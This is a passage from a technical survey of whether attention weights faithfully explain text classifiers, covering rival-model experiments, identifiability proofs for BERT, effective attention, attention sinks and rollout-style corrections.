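Wiegreffe and Pinter answered their own objection about hand-made weights by training rival classifiers. A rival has its own encoder, attention mechanism and output layer. Training pushes it to match the outputs of the original classifier while moving its weights away from the original ones. For each text, its loss is

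$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the rival and $b$ the original. The KL divergence, $\sum_i \alpha_{a,i} \ln(\alpha_{a,i} / \alpha_{b,i})$, becomes large when the rival puts weight on positions where the original puts almost none. The number $\lambda$ determines how much training rewards this difference. Since one set of parameters has to work for every text, a rival has much less freedom than a search that treats each text separately.

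The table shows two rival models for each dataset. The moderate rival had the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4. The other had $\lambda$ set to 0.01, which pushed the weights much further apart.

| Data | F1, original | JSD, moderate rival | F1, moderate rival | JSD, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | F1, $\lambda$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.775 | 0.693 | 0.643 |
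| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.481 | 0.942 | 0.693 | 0.872 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.514 | 0.823 | 0.624 | 0.821 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.405 | 0.906 | 0.691 | 0.885 |

A JSD of 0.405 is large, about the same as swapping weights of 0.92 and 0.08 in a two-word text. On IMDB, the moderate rival's outputs differed from the original's by an average TVD of 0.014. A rival trained only to match the outputs, with $\lambda$ set to 0, differed by 0.011, so training for different weights added only 0.003.

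Rival models trained without the reward for being different ($\lambda = 0$) ended up with attention weights similar to the original model's. The average JSD was only 0.043 on IMDB and at most 0.098 on the other datasets. Ordinary training evidently favours certain weights, even though others would work nearly as well.

With $\lambda$ set to 0.01, the rivals' results differ more between datasets. On IMDB, weights that barely overlapped with the original ones still gave an F1 of 0.885, slightly above the 0.879 for equal weights. On both sets of hospital records, the F1 fell below the score for equal weights. A classifier for those records apparently performs poorly if it avoids the words that the original attended to.

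Wiegreffe and Pinter plot the change in output against the change in weights as $\lambda$ grows. If the output changes quickly at first, the weights are hard to replace, which they take as evidence that attention is a faithful explanation. Most of their curves rise slowly, which is evidence against it. On the diabetes dataset, even modest changes in the weights changed the output substantially. On SST, the rival models' weights could change almost without limit with little effect on the output. On every dataset, Jain and Wallace's substitute weights differed more from the originals than the rival models' weights did, and changed the output less, so their search exaggerated how freely a real model's weights can vary.

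For an IMDB review containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method put all the attention weight on one arbitrary word. The trained rival model still gave several words weights above 0.1. The original classifier and both alternatives gave the positive class a probability above 0.998.

The rival models' results confirm that predictions alone do not determine the heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg spell out the assumption needed to conclude that the original heatmap is also unfaithful, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under that assumption, a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. But two programs can sort a list in different ways and return the same result, and two classifiers might likewise reach the same labels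 through different words. Each heatmap could then be faithful to its own model.

Another possibility is that the rival's encoder has learned to carry evidence from "brilliant" to a neighbouring position, and the rival puts its attention weight there. Both classifiers would then rely on the same word while their heatmaps showed different ones, and at least one of the heatmaps would be wrong. The weights alone can't distinguish these cases, but deleting words from the texts and comparing how the two classifiers respond would help.

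Developers can also train models to use words to which they give little attention, as *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* demonstrates.

### Weights as a guide for a model without context

For their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that transforms each word's embedding separately, without access to neighbouring words. They imposed fixed weights on the results in both training and testing. If the LSTM classifier's attention weights are higher for informative words, using them should help this model, which has no other information about context.

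| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival with $\lambda$ = 0.001 | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple model had a higher F1 score with the attention weights of the original LSTM classifier than with weights it learned itself. On IMDB, it matched the full LSTM classifier's score of 0.902. This is the best evidence in the debate that trained attention weights on words are far from arbitrary.

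The rival's weights performed poorly on three of the four datasets. On SST, they did worse than a model that called every sentence positive, which would score 0.67. On the fourth dataset, anemia, they did as well as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases, the few words that identify them, and this rival's greater similarity to the original, with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere. The share of positive cases can explain only part of it, since always predicting chronic anemia would give an F1 of 0.78.

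The test measures how useful the weights are to a second model. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the weights as a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model, but a word's influence is always on a particular model. A word can receive a large weight because it is an excellent clue to the class, even if the LSTM classifier would compute the same output from any of its hidden states.

The weights may also pass on part of the LSTM's conclusion. Suppose a review contains both "good" and "bad", with evidence of +2 and −2 in the simple model. Equal weights on the two words give a logit of 0. If the LSTM has detected from the context that the review is favourable, it may assign weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which give the simple model a logit of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77. The simple model improves because the weights carry information that the LSTM drew from the whole review. Yang and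 colleagues had already found that the weight of "good" rises with the review's rating.

The poor results from the rival's weights can also count against heatmaps. The rival that supplied the IMDB weights had an F1 of 0.905 on its own, as good as the original, but its weights fell on words that were of little use to the simple model. Its hidden states at those positions probably contained information from other words. An LSTM classifier can therefore be accurate and still produce a heatmap that misleads anyone who reads it as a list of clues. This rival was trained to push its weights away from the useful words, so it does not show how often ordinary classifiers produce misleading heatmaps.

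Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that some LSTM classifiers have accurate rival models with different attention weights, which should make researchers cautious about treating a heatmap as the only correct explanation of a decision. But they think this doesn't undermine the use of heatmaps as plausible explanations. They recommend that developers run these tests on their own models, because the results depend so much on the task.

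### Changing the weights and nothing else

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) reject attention as a causal explanation on more general grounds. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. To establish this, an experimenter has to make what they call a surgical intervention, changing one variable while holding the other relevant ones fixed.

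Grimsley and colleagues argue that neither Jain and Wallace nor Serrano and Smith intervened on attention while keeping all the other variables fixed. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, summarise the argument as showing that this cannot be done. Attention takes its input from the layers before it, so the relevant system includes those layers too. Grimsley and colleagues conclude that attention is, by definition, not causal explanation, and advise researchers to look for non-causal kinds.

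They also point out that an unintuitive heatmap from substitute weights isn't necessarily wrong, since the classifier may have found a real connection that people would not expect.

Grimsley and colleagues' general argument is too strong for a classifier with a single attention layer. They illustrate a surgical intervention with three variables, in which A affects B and C, and B also affects C. Holding B fixed isolates the direct effect of A on C. The last steps of such a classifier have the same structure, with the hidden states as A, the weights as B and the output as C. Jain and Wallace held the hidden states fixed when they substituted weights, and held the weights fixed when they computed gradient importance. Nothing else reaches the output layer, so the first intervention isolates the effect of the weights and the second isolates the direct effect of the hidden states. Grimsley and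 colleagues also argue that the output does not change smoothly with the weights, which is true of the predicted class but not of the probability.

The weights must add up to 1, so raising the weight of one state means lowering the weight of at least one other. An experiment can therefore measure the effect of moving weight from "film" to "awful", but not the effect of the weight on "awful" alone. Letting the total differ from 1 would bring back the problem that rescaling solves in state removal.

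Grimsley and colleagues have a stronger case for their narrower conclusion, that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour. Changing a weight shows how that weight affects the output, given the hidden states. Testing whether a heatmap of the weights shows the influence of the input words requires changing the words themselves.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from Jain and Wallace's experiments. It takes their results as a reason to intervene more, because looking at weights cannot show which parts of a model its output depends on. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise describes altering a mechanism piece by piece as the way to learn what each part contributes.

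Two experiments on transformers show that researchers can at least separate the attention weights from the vectors they multiply. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a model put 99.29% of its attention on one position whenever attention was supposed to add nothing, because the value vector there was close to zero. Replacing that vector with ordinary content while leaving the weights unchanged greatly changed the output. A separate intervention kept the vectors but removed the position and rescaled the remaining weights. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) changed how a model that answers questions about images spread its attention across the image, while holding the total attention on the image fixed. This affected the answers, but even an ideal spread recovered only 49% to 60% of the examples that the model had gained from an additional stage of visual reasoning.

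Interventions are harder to interpret when more layers follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that after researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, to a degree that varies between inputs. A small change in output may therefore mean either that the head had little effect or that other parts compensated for its removal. The recurrent classifiers in the 2019 experiments avoid this problem because only the output layer comes after attention, whereas in BERT-base a change in the first layer passes through eleven more layers.

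## Reading the weights in transformer classifiers

BERT-base has twelve layers with twelve heads each, so a single text produces 144 tables of weights. The natural choice for a heatmap is the CLS row of the last layer, because it is closest to the output. But that layer is also the furthest from the input words, since eleven other layers process them first.

### What the last layer attends to

Let $h_j^{(l)}$ be the state at position $j$ after layer $l$, with $h_j^{(0)}$ as the input vector of the word at that position. A head in layer $l$ computes, for position $i$,

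$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(l)} v_j^{(l)}, \qquad v_j^{(l)} = h_j^{(l-1)} W_V^{(l)}$$

where $W_V^{(l)}$ is the head's learned matrix for values. Only in the first layer does each weight multiply a vector computed from a single word. In the twelfth layer, the value vectors come from states that eleven layers of attention have already mixed. A large weight at the position of "awful" then applies to whatever those layers have stored there. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of how transformers fail, add that the weights become more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular input tokens.

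Residual connections cause a separate problem. The CLS state after layer 12 is partly a copy of the state after layer 11, and this copy has no attention weight in the last layer. Suppose heads in layer 9 move the evidence from "awful" to the CLS position. The last layer's heatmap could then show all the weight on a punctuation mark, even if the classifier calls the review negative because of "awful".

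Some classifiers don't rely on the CLS state alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a variant, MaxPoolBERT, that takes maximum values across layers and tokens because the final CLS state leaves out useful information held elsewhere. In such a classifier, the CLS row of the last layer's attention weights covers only one of several routes to the output.

Averaging attention weights across heads doesn't solve the problem of choosing one, because it counts every head equally, even those that barely affect the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports an experiment in which Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed very little to performance, although the remaining heads may have compensated. Suppose one head puts 0.8 of its weight on "film" and 0.1 on "awful" but moves the logit by only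 0.01, while another puts 0.1 on "film" and 0.8 on "awful" and moves the logit by 2. Both words have an average weight of 0.45, so they have the same colour in the heatmap.

### How much of a word remains at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues, in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT-base mixes its input. They used 408 pairs of sentences from a paraphrase dataset, with each pair 26 to 92 tokens long. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a marker. BERT splits "foodservice" into four pieces, so the word has four weights, which a heatmap has to combine.

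Their measure is based on gradients. For each hidden state, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in each token's input vector $x_i$, then divided each response by the total:

$$c_{ij}^{(l)} = \frac{\left\| \partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial x_i \right\|}{\sum_k \left\| \partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial x_k \right\|}$$

The double bars stand for the size of the derivative. The result is the share of token $i$ in the state at position $j$, and the shares in each state add up to 1. If the derivatives of the state at "film" with respect to "an", "awful" and "film" have sizes 1, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

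| After layer | Median share of the token at its own position | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By the last layer, the rest of the text accounts for almost 90% of the state at a token's position. The token's own share is still about six times the equal share, which is 1.7% in an average pair of 58 tokens. If a last-layer head puts a weight of 0.5 on a typical position, only about 0.05 traces back to the token displayed there. At three in ten positions, the token in the heatmap isn't the largest contributor to the state.

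When attention weights credit the wrong word, the right one is often nearby. Averaged over all positions, a token's closest neighbours contribute the most context to it in every layer, although distant tokens contribute a larger share in later layers. A heavily weighted word in a last-layer heatmap may therefore at least indicate the right phrase.

The CLS state is an exception. It drew most heavily on the tokens around the separator between the two sentences, especially those directly before and after it. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's pretraining, which included predicting whether one sentence follows another.

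These figures are for BERT before it is fine-tuned for classification. Brunner and colleagues chose the pretrained model because their measure doesn't depend on a task. But fine-tuning changes the model's states, especially in the last layers, so the shares in a finished classifier may be higher or lower.

A token's share also counts every change it makes to a state, even changes that don't affect the predicted class. For example, a token could account for half of a state by adding grammatical information that the output layer doesn't use. The shares measure how much of each token is mixed into a state, so a word's influence on the decision has to be measured separately, at the output.

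### Recognising a word and measuring its influence

One result from the same experiments seems to favour heatmaps. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover each token's input vector from its last-layer state. They then picked the token in the same text whose input vector was closest in direction to the map's output, and this was the correct token 93% of the time. Even without a trained map, most states stayed close to their own input vectors up to the fourth layer.

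Pretraining encourages BERT to keep information about each word in that word's hidden state, which Tutek and Šnajder argued the classification loss does not do. It hides 15% of the tokens and has the model predict them from context, a task that can use the final state at any position. Adapting BERT to classification removes that pressure, because only the final CLS state then affects the loss.

A hidden state can identify its own word even if most of its content comes from elsewhere. Suppose that in the earlier example, "an awful film", each hidden state has two entries, one that identifies the word and one that holds evidence about the class. The state at "film" contains the identity of "film" and the value −2.1, which comes entirely from "awful". A linear map can always recover "film" from the first entry, but the output layer uses only the second, so it responds to "awful".

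The recovery test is also easy to pass. The search only has to pick the right token out of the few dozen in the text, so a little information about the word is enough. Brunner and colleagues could also recover neighbouring tokens from the same state, though less often. One state can therefore identify several words, and identifying them doesn't show how to divide the state's influence among them.

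### Different weights with the same output

In substitution tests on recurrent classifiers, replacing the attention weights with very different ones could leave the output almost unchanged. For transformers, Brunner and colleagues proved that in a long text, different weights can give exactly the same output. They call a head's weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if a head has three positions whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. A heatmap would show the middle word as darkest with the first set and palest with the second, but every later layer receives the same number.

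The two sets differ by (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights keeps their total at 1, because its entries add up to 0. It also leaves the output unchanged, because 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0. All weights of the form $(0.2 + s,\ 0.6 - 2s,\ 0.2 + s)$ therefore give an output of 2. No weight is negative for $s$ between −0.2 and 0.3, and the middle word's weight falls from 1 to 0 over that range.

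In general, let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the value vectors after the head's output projection. A change $\tilde{a}$ to a row of weights has no effect if

$$\tilde{a}\, T = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{a} \cdot \mathbf{1} = 0$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The value vectors in BERT-base have 64 entries, so the first condition amounts to at most 64 independent equations, and the second adds one more. The number of unknowns is the number of tokens $n$. If $n$ is greater than 65, at least $n - 65$ independent directions remain free. A film review of 179 tokens has at least 114.

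The new weights also have to be non-negative. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any free direction keeps all the weights positive. The largest possible step depends on the text. If nearly all of a head's weight is on one position, the other weights are so small that even a short step may make one of them negative.

The argument doesn't apply to texts of 64 tokens or fewer if their value vectors are linearly independent. It therefore usually doesn't apply to a heatmap of a single sentence from a film review, but the objection about mixing still applies to short texts.

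A heatmap shows the weights the head computed, but when those weights are non-identifiable, some of the differences between them had no effect on the head's output. If a heatmap puts 0.6 on one word and 0.2 on another, that entire difference may have had no effect.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing that part. They split each row of weights into a component that $T$ turns into zero and a component at right angles to it. They call the second component effective attention:

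$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}(T)$, the left null space of $T$, contains every vector $\tilde{a}$ for which $\tilde{a}\,T = 0$. In the small example, it contains every vector at right angles to (1, 2, 3), so effective attention has to be a multiple of (1, 2, 3). It also has to give an output of 2. Since (1, 2, 3) · (1, 2, 3) = 14, the multiple is 2/14, and

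$$a^{\perp} = \tfrac{2}{14}\,(1, 2, 3) \approx (0.14,\ 0.29,\ 0.43)$$

Both sets of weights have this same effective attention. Its entries add up to 0.86 because the definition doesn't require them to add up to 1. In other cases, some entries are negative.

Effective attention is unique, but it can be a worse guide to influence than the original weights. If a different middle word changed the value there from 2 to 3 and the weights stayed fixed, the output would rise by 0.6 with the first set of weights and by 0.2 with the second. Effective attention for that word is 0.29 in both cases, which matches neither change. The part of the weights that Brunner and colleagues remove has no effect on the output for this text, but it does affect how much the output would change if a word were replaced. Their method also gives the most weight to the third word, whose value is largest, although that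 word is at most tied for first in either set of original weights.

In real models, effective attention mostly changes the weight on markers and punctuation. Brunner and colleagues compared the original and effective weights in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical below 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages got longer. The original weights peaked sharply on the separator in the middle layers, but the effective weights did not. In one head, removing the null component exposed a large weight between "make" and the pronoun "them" 48 positions away, but Brunner and colleagues warn against generalising from a single passage.

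In a larger test, Sun and Marasović (2021, *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*) adapted BERT-base to five tasks and replaced standard attention with effective attention when running the finished models. An image classifier then sorted 1,000 tables of weights by visual pattern. One pattern was a vertical stripe, which appears when many positions attend to the same token, usually a marker.

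| Task | Vertical stripes, standard attention | Vertical stripes, effective attention |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, inference | 27.9% | 11.5% |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 31.8% | 13.0% |
| QNLI, questions and answers | 27.9% | 5.1% |
| SST-2, film-review sentences | 17.6% | 14.6% |
| STS-B, sentence similarity | 35.5% | 13.6% |

They also examined the CLS row of the last layer, which is the row people would draw as a heatmap. With standard attention, the separator was one of the two most heavily weighted kinds of token in every task except QNLI. With effective attention, it dropped out of the top two in every task except SST-2, and nouns, verbs and pronouns gained weight. The weight on CLS itself hardly changed, although the passage Brunner and colleagues examined had suggested it would disappear.

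The size of these changes is puzzling. For texts of 64 tokens or fewer, the two kinds of weights should be the same, and the MRPC pairs in the earlier experiments averaged 58 tokens. Sun and Marasović state the condition for the maximum input length, which was 128, so the padding added to short inputs may have counted as extra positions. If so, part of the change comes from how they prepared the input. Anyone who computes effective attention for a heatmap should leave the padding out.

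### Two replies to the proof

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof leaves out how a head computes its weights. It shows that other weights would give the same output, but not that the head could produce them. A head computes its scores by multiplying queries and keys, each with 64 entries, so its table of scores can have a rank of at most 64. Many tables of weights would require scores of a higher rank.

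This restriction matters because, with the keys fixed, one row of a head's weights can change only through the 64 numbers in a query. Keeping the head's output the same puts 64 conditions on those numbers. With as many conditions as unknowns, the weights usually can't change gradually without changing the output, even if they could in many directions when chosen freely.

To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a transformer on IMDB and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative tables of weights. All of these tables required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce. This is good evidence that a real head has less freedom than the proof implies. It doesn't show that the weights are unique, because randomly constructed alternatives would almost never meet such a strict condition, even if other alternatives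 did. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights can still be non-unique.

They also changed the architecture, giving each value vector 512 entries to match the maximum number of tokens, and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. In theory, this makes the weights identifiable for texts of up to 512 tokens. On IMDB, they found that the weights were identifiable for texts of up to about 380 tokens.

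The change lowered accuracy slightly or not at all in most tests across ten datasets. On IMDB, the variant reached 87.7% with keys of 64 entries, against 80.3% for the standard design. With keys of one entry, the figures were 88.8% and 88.4%. On SST, the variant did worse with the smallest keys, at 59.9% against 64.3%. Shortening the keys also makes the weights more nearly unique, and it tended to raise accuracy in the standard design.

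These classifiers had a single transformer layer, so their attention weights multiplied values computed from individual words. With more layers, the weights after the first layer would again multiply states that mix information from several words, and being unique would not make those weights easier to assign to individual words.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, agree with removing the ineffective part but want the result to remain proper weights. Their "efficient attention" removes only directions of change that leave both the output and the total weight the same. In the small example, the only such direction is (1, −2, 1). Removing it from either (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) or (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which adds up to 1 and keeps the output at 2.

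Efficient attention can be negative, although they also claim to prove that it can't. With the same values, the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) become about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09), which add up to 1 and give the original output of 1.15. An ordinary heatmap therefore can't always show efficient attention.

Naim and Asher tested the method on the kind of classifiers Wiegreffe and Pinter had used, which are not transformers. The predictions stayed nearly the same when they replaced the original weights with efficient attention, as the algebra implies, but changed when they replaced one set of efficient weights with a different set. Naim and Asher take this as evidence that efficient attention can support a causal explanation.

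Naim and Asher also report that efficient attention tends to be close to even, and they suggest that this is why classifiers with equal weights perform so well. This is discouraging for anyone reading a heatmap, because if the part of the weights that matters is nearly the same for every word, it doesn't single out the words behind a decision.

### Weight on separators and punctuation

The peaks on separators are an example of an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large weight but contributes little. In BERT, the early heads attend heavily to CLS, the middle-layer heads to the separator, and the deepest heads to full stops and commas. *JTCSE* (2025), a paper on improving sentence representations, also reports that the deeper layers of BERT-like models put too much weight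 on the separator or the final punctuation mark.

The usual explanation is that softmax forces every row of weights to add up to 1. A head that attends to negations must still put its weight somewhere when a sentence has none. If the weight goes to a position whose value vector is close to zero, as in the model from *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, the head adds almost nothing, and the residual connection carries the old state forward with little change.

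*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) supports part of this account. It found that a sink's value vector varies much less than those of other tokens, and concluded that sinks form regardless of what a token means. Brunner and colleagues' result for the middle layers of BERT also fits, since the peak on the separator was in the part of the weights that had no effect.

Developers often hide markers such as the separator before drawing a heatmap, which can make it more misleading. Suppose a head puts 0.90 on the separator, 0.04 on "awful" and 0.06 on the remaining words. Hiding the separator and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 raises the weight on "awful" to 0.40. The word would then look like the main reason for the decision, although the head may have contributed almost nothing. A careful display would state the total weight on the words before rescaling, so that readers can tell whether this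 has happened.

A marker can also carry information. Like the full stop in a recurrent classifier, the separator may hold a summary of the text. *Attention Sinks* (2025) gives a two-layer mathematical construction in which the separator has a different use. In the first layer, all the tokens after a separator put their attention weight on it and receive the same tag from its value vector. The second layer uses the tags to pick out those tokens and average them. The separator has no meaning as a word, but the weight on it is essential to the result. The construction proves that a sink can be useful, but it doesn't show how often sinks in trained classifiers are.

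How to read the weight on CLS is still in dispute. Effective attention barely reduces it, but Sun and Marasović note that Kobayashi and colleagues found that CLS contributes little when the size of the value vectors is taken into account. To test whether a marker such as CLS matters in a particular classifier, one can replace its value vector with that vector's average over many texts and see whether the predictions change.

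### Language models as classifiers

Many classifiers are now general language models prompted for a label. The prompt includes the review, and the class is whichever of "positive" and "negative" is more probable as the next token. The model predicts that token at the last position, so the natural row of attention weights to show in a heatmap is the one for that position.

Models such as Llama and Mistral let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a weight on a word may partly reflect earlier words but never later ones. The state at the first position can't contain anything from the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same marker, that marker's value vector is therefore always the same. A weight on the marker cannot bring in evidence from the review, although the amount of weight left for the other tokens may depend on the review.

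Most of these heads put their largest weight on the first token. Su and colleagues cite a figure of 98% for Llama and other widely used models. If a heatmap includes the first token, the weights on other tokens may be hard to see.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes that these sinks help keep the states at later positions from blending together, because the head puts weight on a token with nothing to add. In models always trained with the beginning-of-text marker first, removing the marker from the input removed the sink. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), when the marker was moved to position 8, the sink in Llama and Mistral moved with it. In Qwen, which doesn't add a marker automatically, whatever token came first was the sink. So if a review begins with "Terrible", that word might be dark in the heatmap for reasons unrelated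 to its meaning.

The same paper tested whether the most heavily weighted positions collect the content of the text. It trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a text's topic from the state at one position. In these models, the probes did no better than chance at the positions with the most attention and did best at other positions. In Qwen, they reached an accuracy of only 0.22 at positions with sink scores of 0.95 to 0.99. In Mistral, the positions where the probes did best, with accuracies of about 0.40, had sink scores below 0.01.

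Outside the sinks, a good deal of weight still falls on tokens without relevant content. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted this remaining weight in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens. Content words at least 65 tokens back received 18.4% of it, and function words in the same range received 17.3%. The paper concludes that these distant function words, like the first few dozen tokens of a document, mainly keep the total in softmax at the level the model has learned to work with. A heatmap of the weights doesn't distinguish them from words whose content the model uses.

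*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the 2019 experiments mostly used classifiers built around encoders, so they provide little evidence about such models. More recent tests give mixed results. Basu and Chakraborty averaged the weights over all layers and found that attention clearly beat random selection in fewer than half of the cases. Huang and Chan tested only the last layer in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

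They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on film reviews from IMDB, film-review sentences from SST-2, and yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. For each text, they randomly set some input vectors to zero, with probabilities based on a method's scores. One test was more likely to keep tokens with high scores and measured how well this preserved the model's output. The other was more likely to remove them and measured how much the output changed. They adjusted the scores so that every method kept or removed the same expected number of tokens, because methods with higher average scores would otherwise have kept more of the text.

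In the first test, attention did better than random scores on all three datasets in both models. On SST-2, for example, it scored 0.592 and 0.453, compared with 0.549 and 0.317 for random scores. In the second test, attention did worse than random scores on SST-2 in both models, with 0.296 and 0.336 compared with 0.312 and 0.466. It did slightly better than random scores on IMDB in both models, and on BoolQ it did better in one model and worse in the other.

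The last layer's weights therefore contain some information about which tokens are enough to preserve a decision. They are a poor guide to which tokens the decision depends on, at least for single sentences, where removing tokens at random changed the output more than removing them by weight. Even in the first test, Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores only when at least half of the tokens remained.

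One of their examples is a long negative review containing the phrase "very little positive". Their own method, which combines attention scores with gradients and value vectors, highlighted the whole phrase. The other methods tended to pick out single tokens, such as "positive" or one of its neighbours. A heatmap with "positive" as its darkest word would suggest that the model had misread the review, even though it had classified it correctly.

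## Correcting the weights for mixing and for what they multiply

An attention weight does not account for the vector it multiplies or for how words are mixed in that vector. Effective attention does not correct for the mixing. Since 2020, researchers have proposed other corrections that take more and more of the rest of the model into account.

### The length of the weighted vector

A head adds up vectors, so a position with a large weight contributes little if its vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position $i$ as

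$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the state entering the layer at position $j$, $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce the value vector, and $W_O$ projects it back to the model's usual vector length. They replace the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$.

Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.70, "film" 0.20 and "awful" 0.10, and the lengths of their vectors are 0.2, 1 and 5. The weighted vectors then have lengths of 0.14, 0.20 and 0.50. The separator has the largest weight but the shortest weighted vector, and "awful" moves from last to first.

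Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in a pretrained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages of about 122 tokens each. Within a head, the standard deviation of $\|f(x)\|$ was on average 22% of its mean, and in one head of the second layer the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, so heads that attended more to a separator tended to have shorter vectors there. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the explanation of attention sinks that a head puts its weight on a separator when it has nothing to add.

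Among ordinary words, rarer ones also had longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its average vector length was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. BERT apparently plays down common words through shorter vectors and hardly at all through its attention weights.

When a layer has several heads, one can add their weighted vectors for each position and then measure the length of the sum. This solves the problem with averaging weights over heads, because a head that barely changes the state adds little to the sum.

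Scoring a vector by its length leaves out its direction, though. If two words contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0) to a state, both score 3, but together they add nothing. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on the output. Above the first layer, the vector at "film" may still carry mostly information from "awful", so the correction can credit "film" with the influence of "awful".

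### Tracing weights back through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, take on the mixing between positions. They treat the model as a network of paths from the input words up to the final state, with attention weights on the connections. Their first method, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the weights over all heads to get one table, $\bar{A}_l$.
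2. Average that table with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This stands for the residual connection, which carries each state forward unchanged.
3. Multiply the tables of all layers.

$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = \hat{A}_l \, \tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = \hat{A}_1$$

For example, a two-layer classifier might read the text "awful film" and compute its output from the first position. In layer 1, the weights are (0.8, 0.2) for the first position and (0.6, 0.4) for the second. In layer 2, the weights for the first position are (0.1, 0.9), so a heatmap of the last layer would show "film" much darker than "awful".

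Averaging with the identity turns the layer 1 rows into (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), and the layer 2 row into (0.55, 0.45). Multiplying gives

$$0.55 \times (0.9,\ 0.1) + 0.45 \times (0.3,\ 0.7) = (0.63,\ 0.37)$$

"Awful" is now the darker word, mostly because the weights in layer 1 had already moved much of "awful" into the state at "film". Multiplying the tables without the identity would give (0.62, 0.38), almost the same result.

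Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest possible flow between the final state and each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, "awful" can receive 0.55 through the first position and 0.3 through the second, or 0.85 in total. "Film" can receive 0.1 and 0.45, or 0.55. The method computes each word's flow separately, so the totals need not sum to 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.61 and 0.39.

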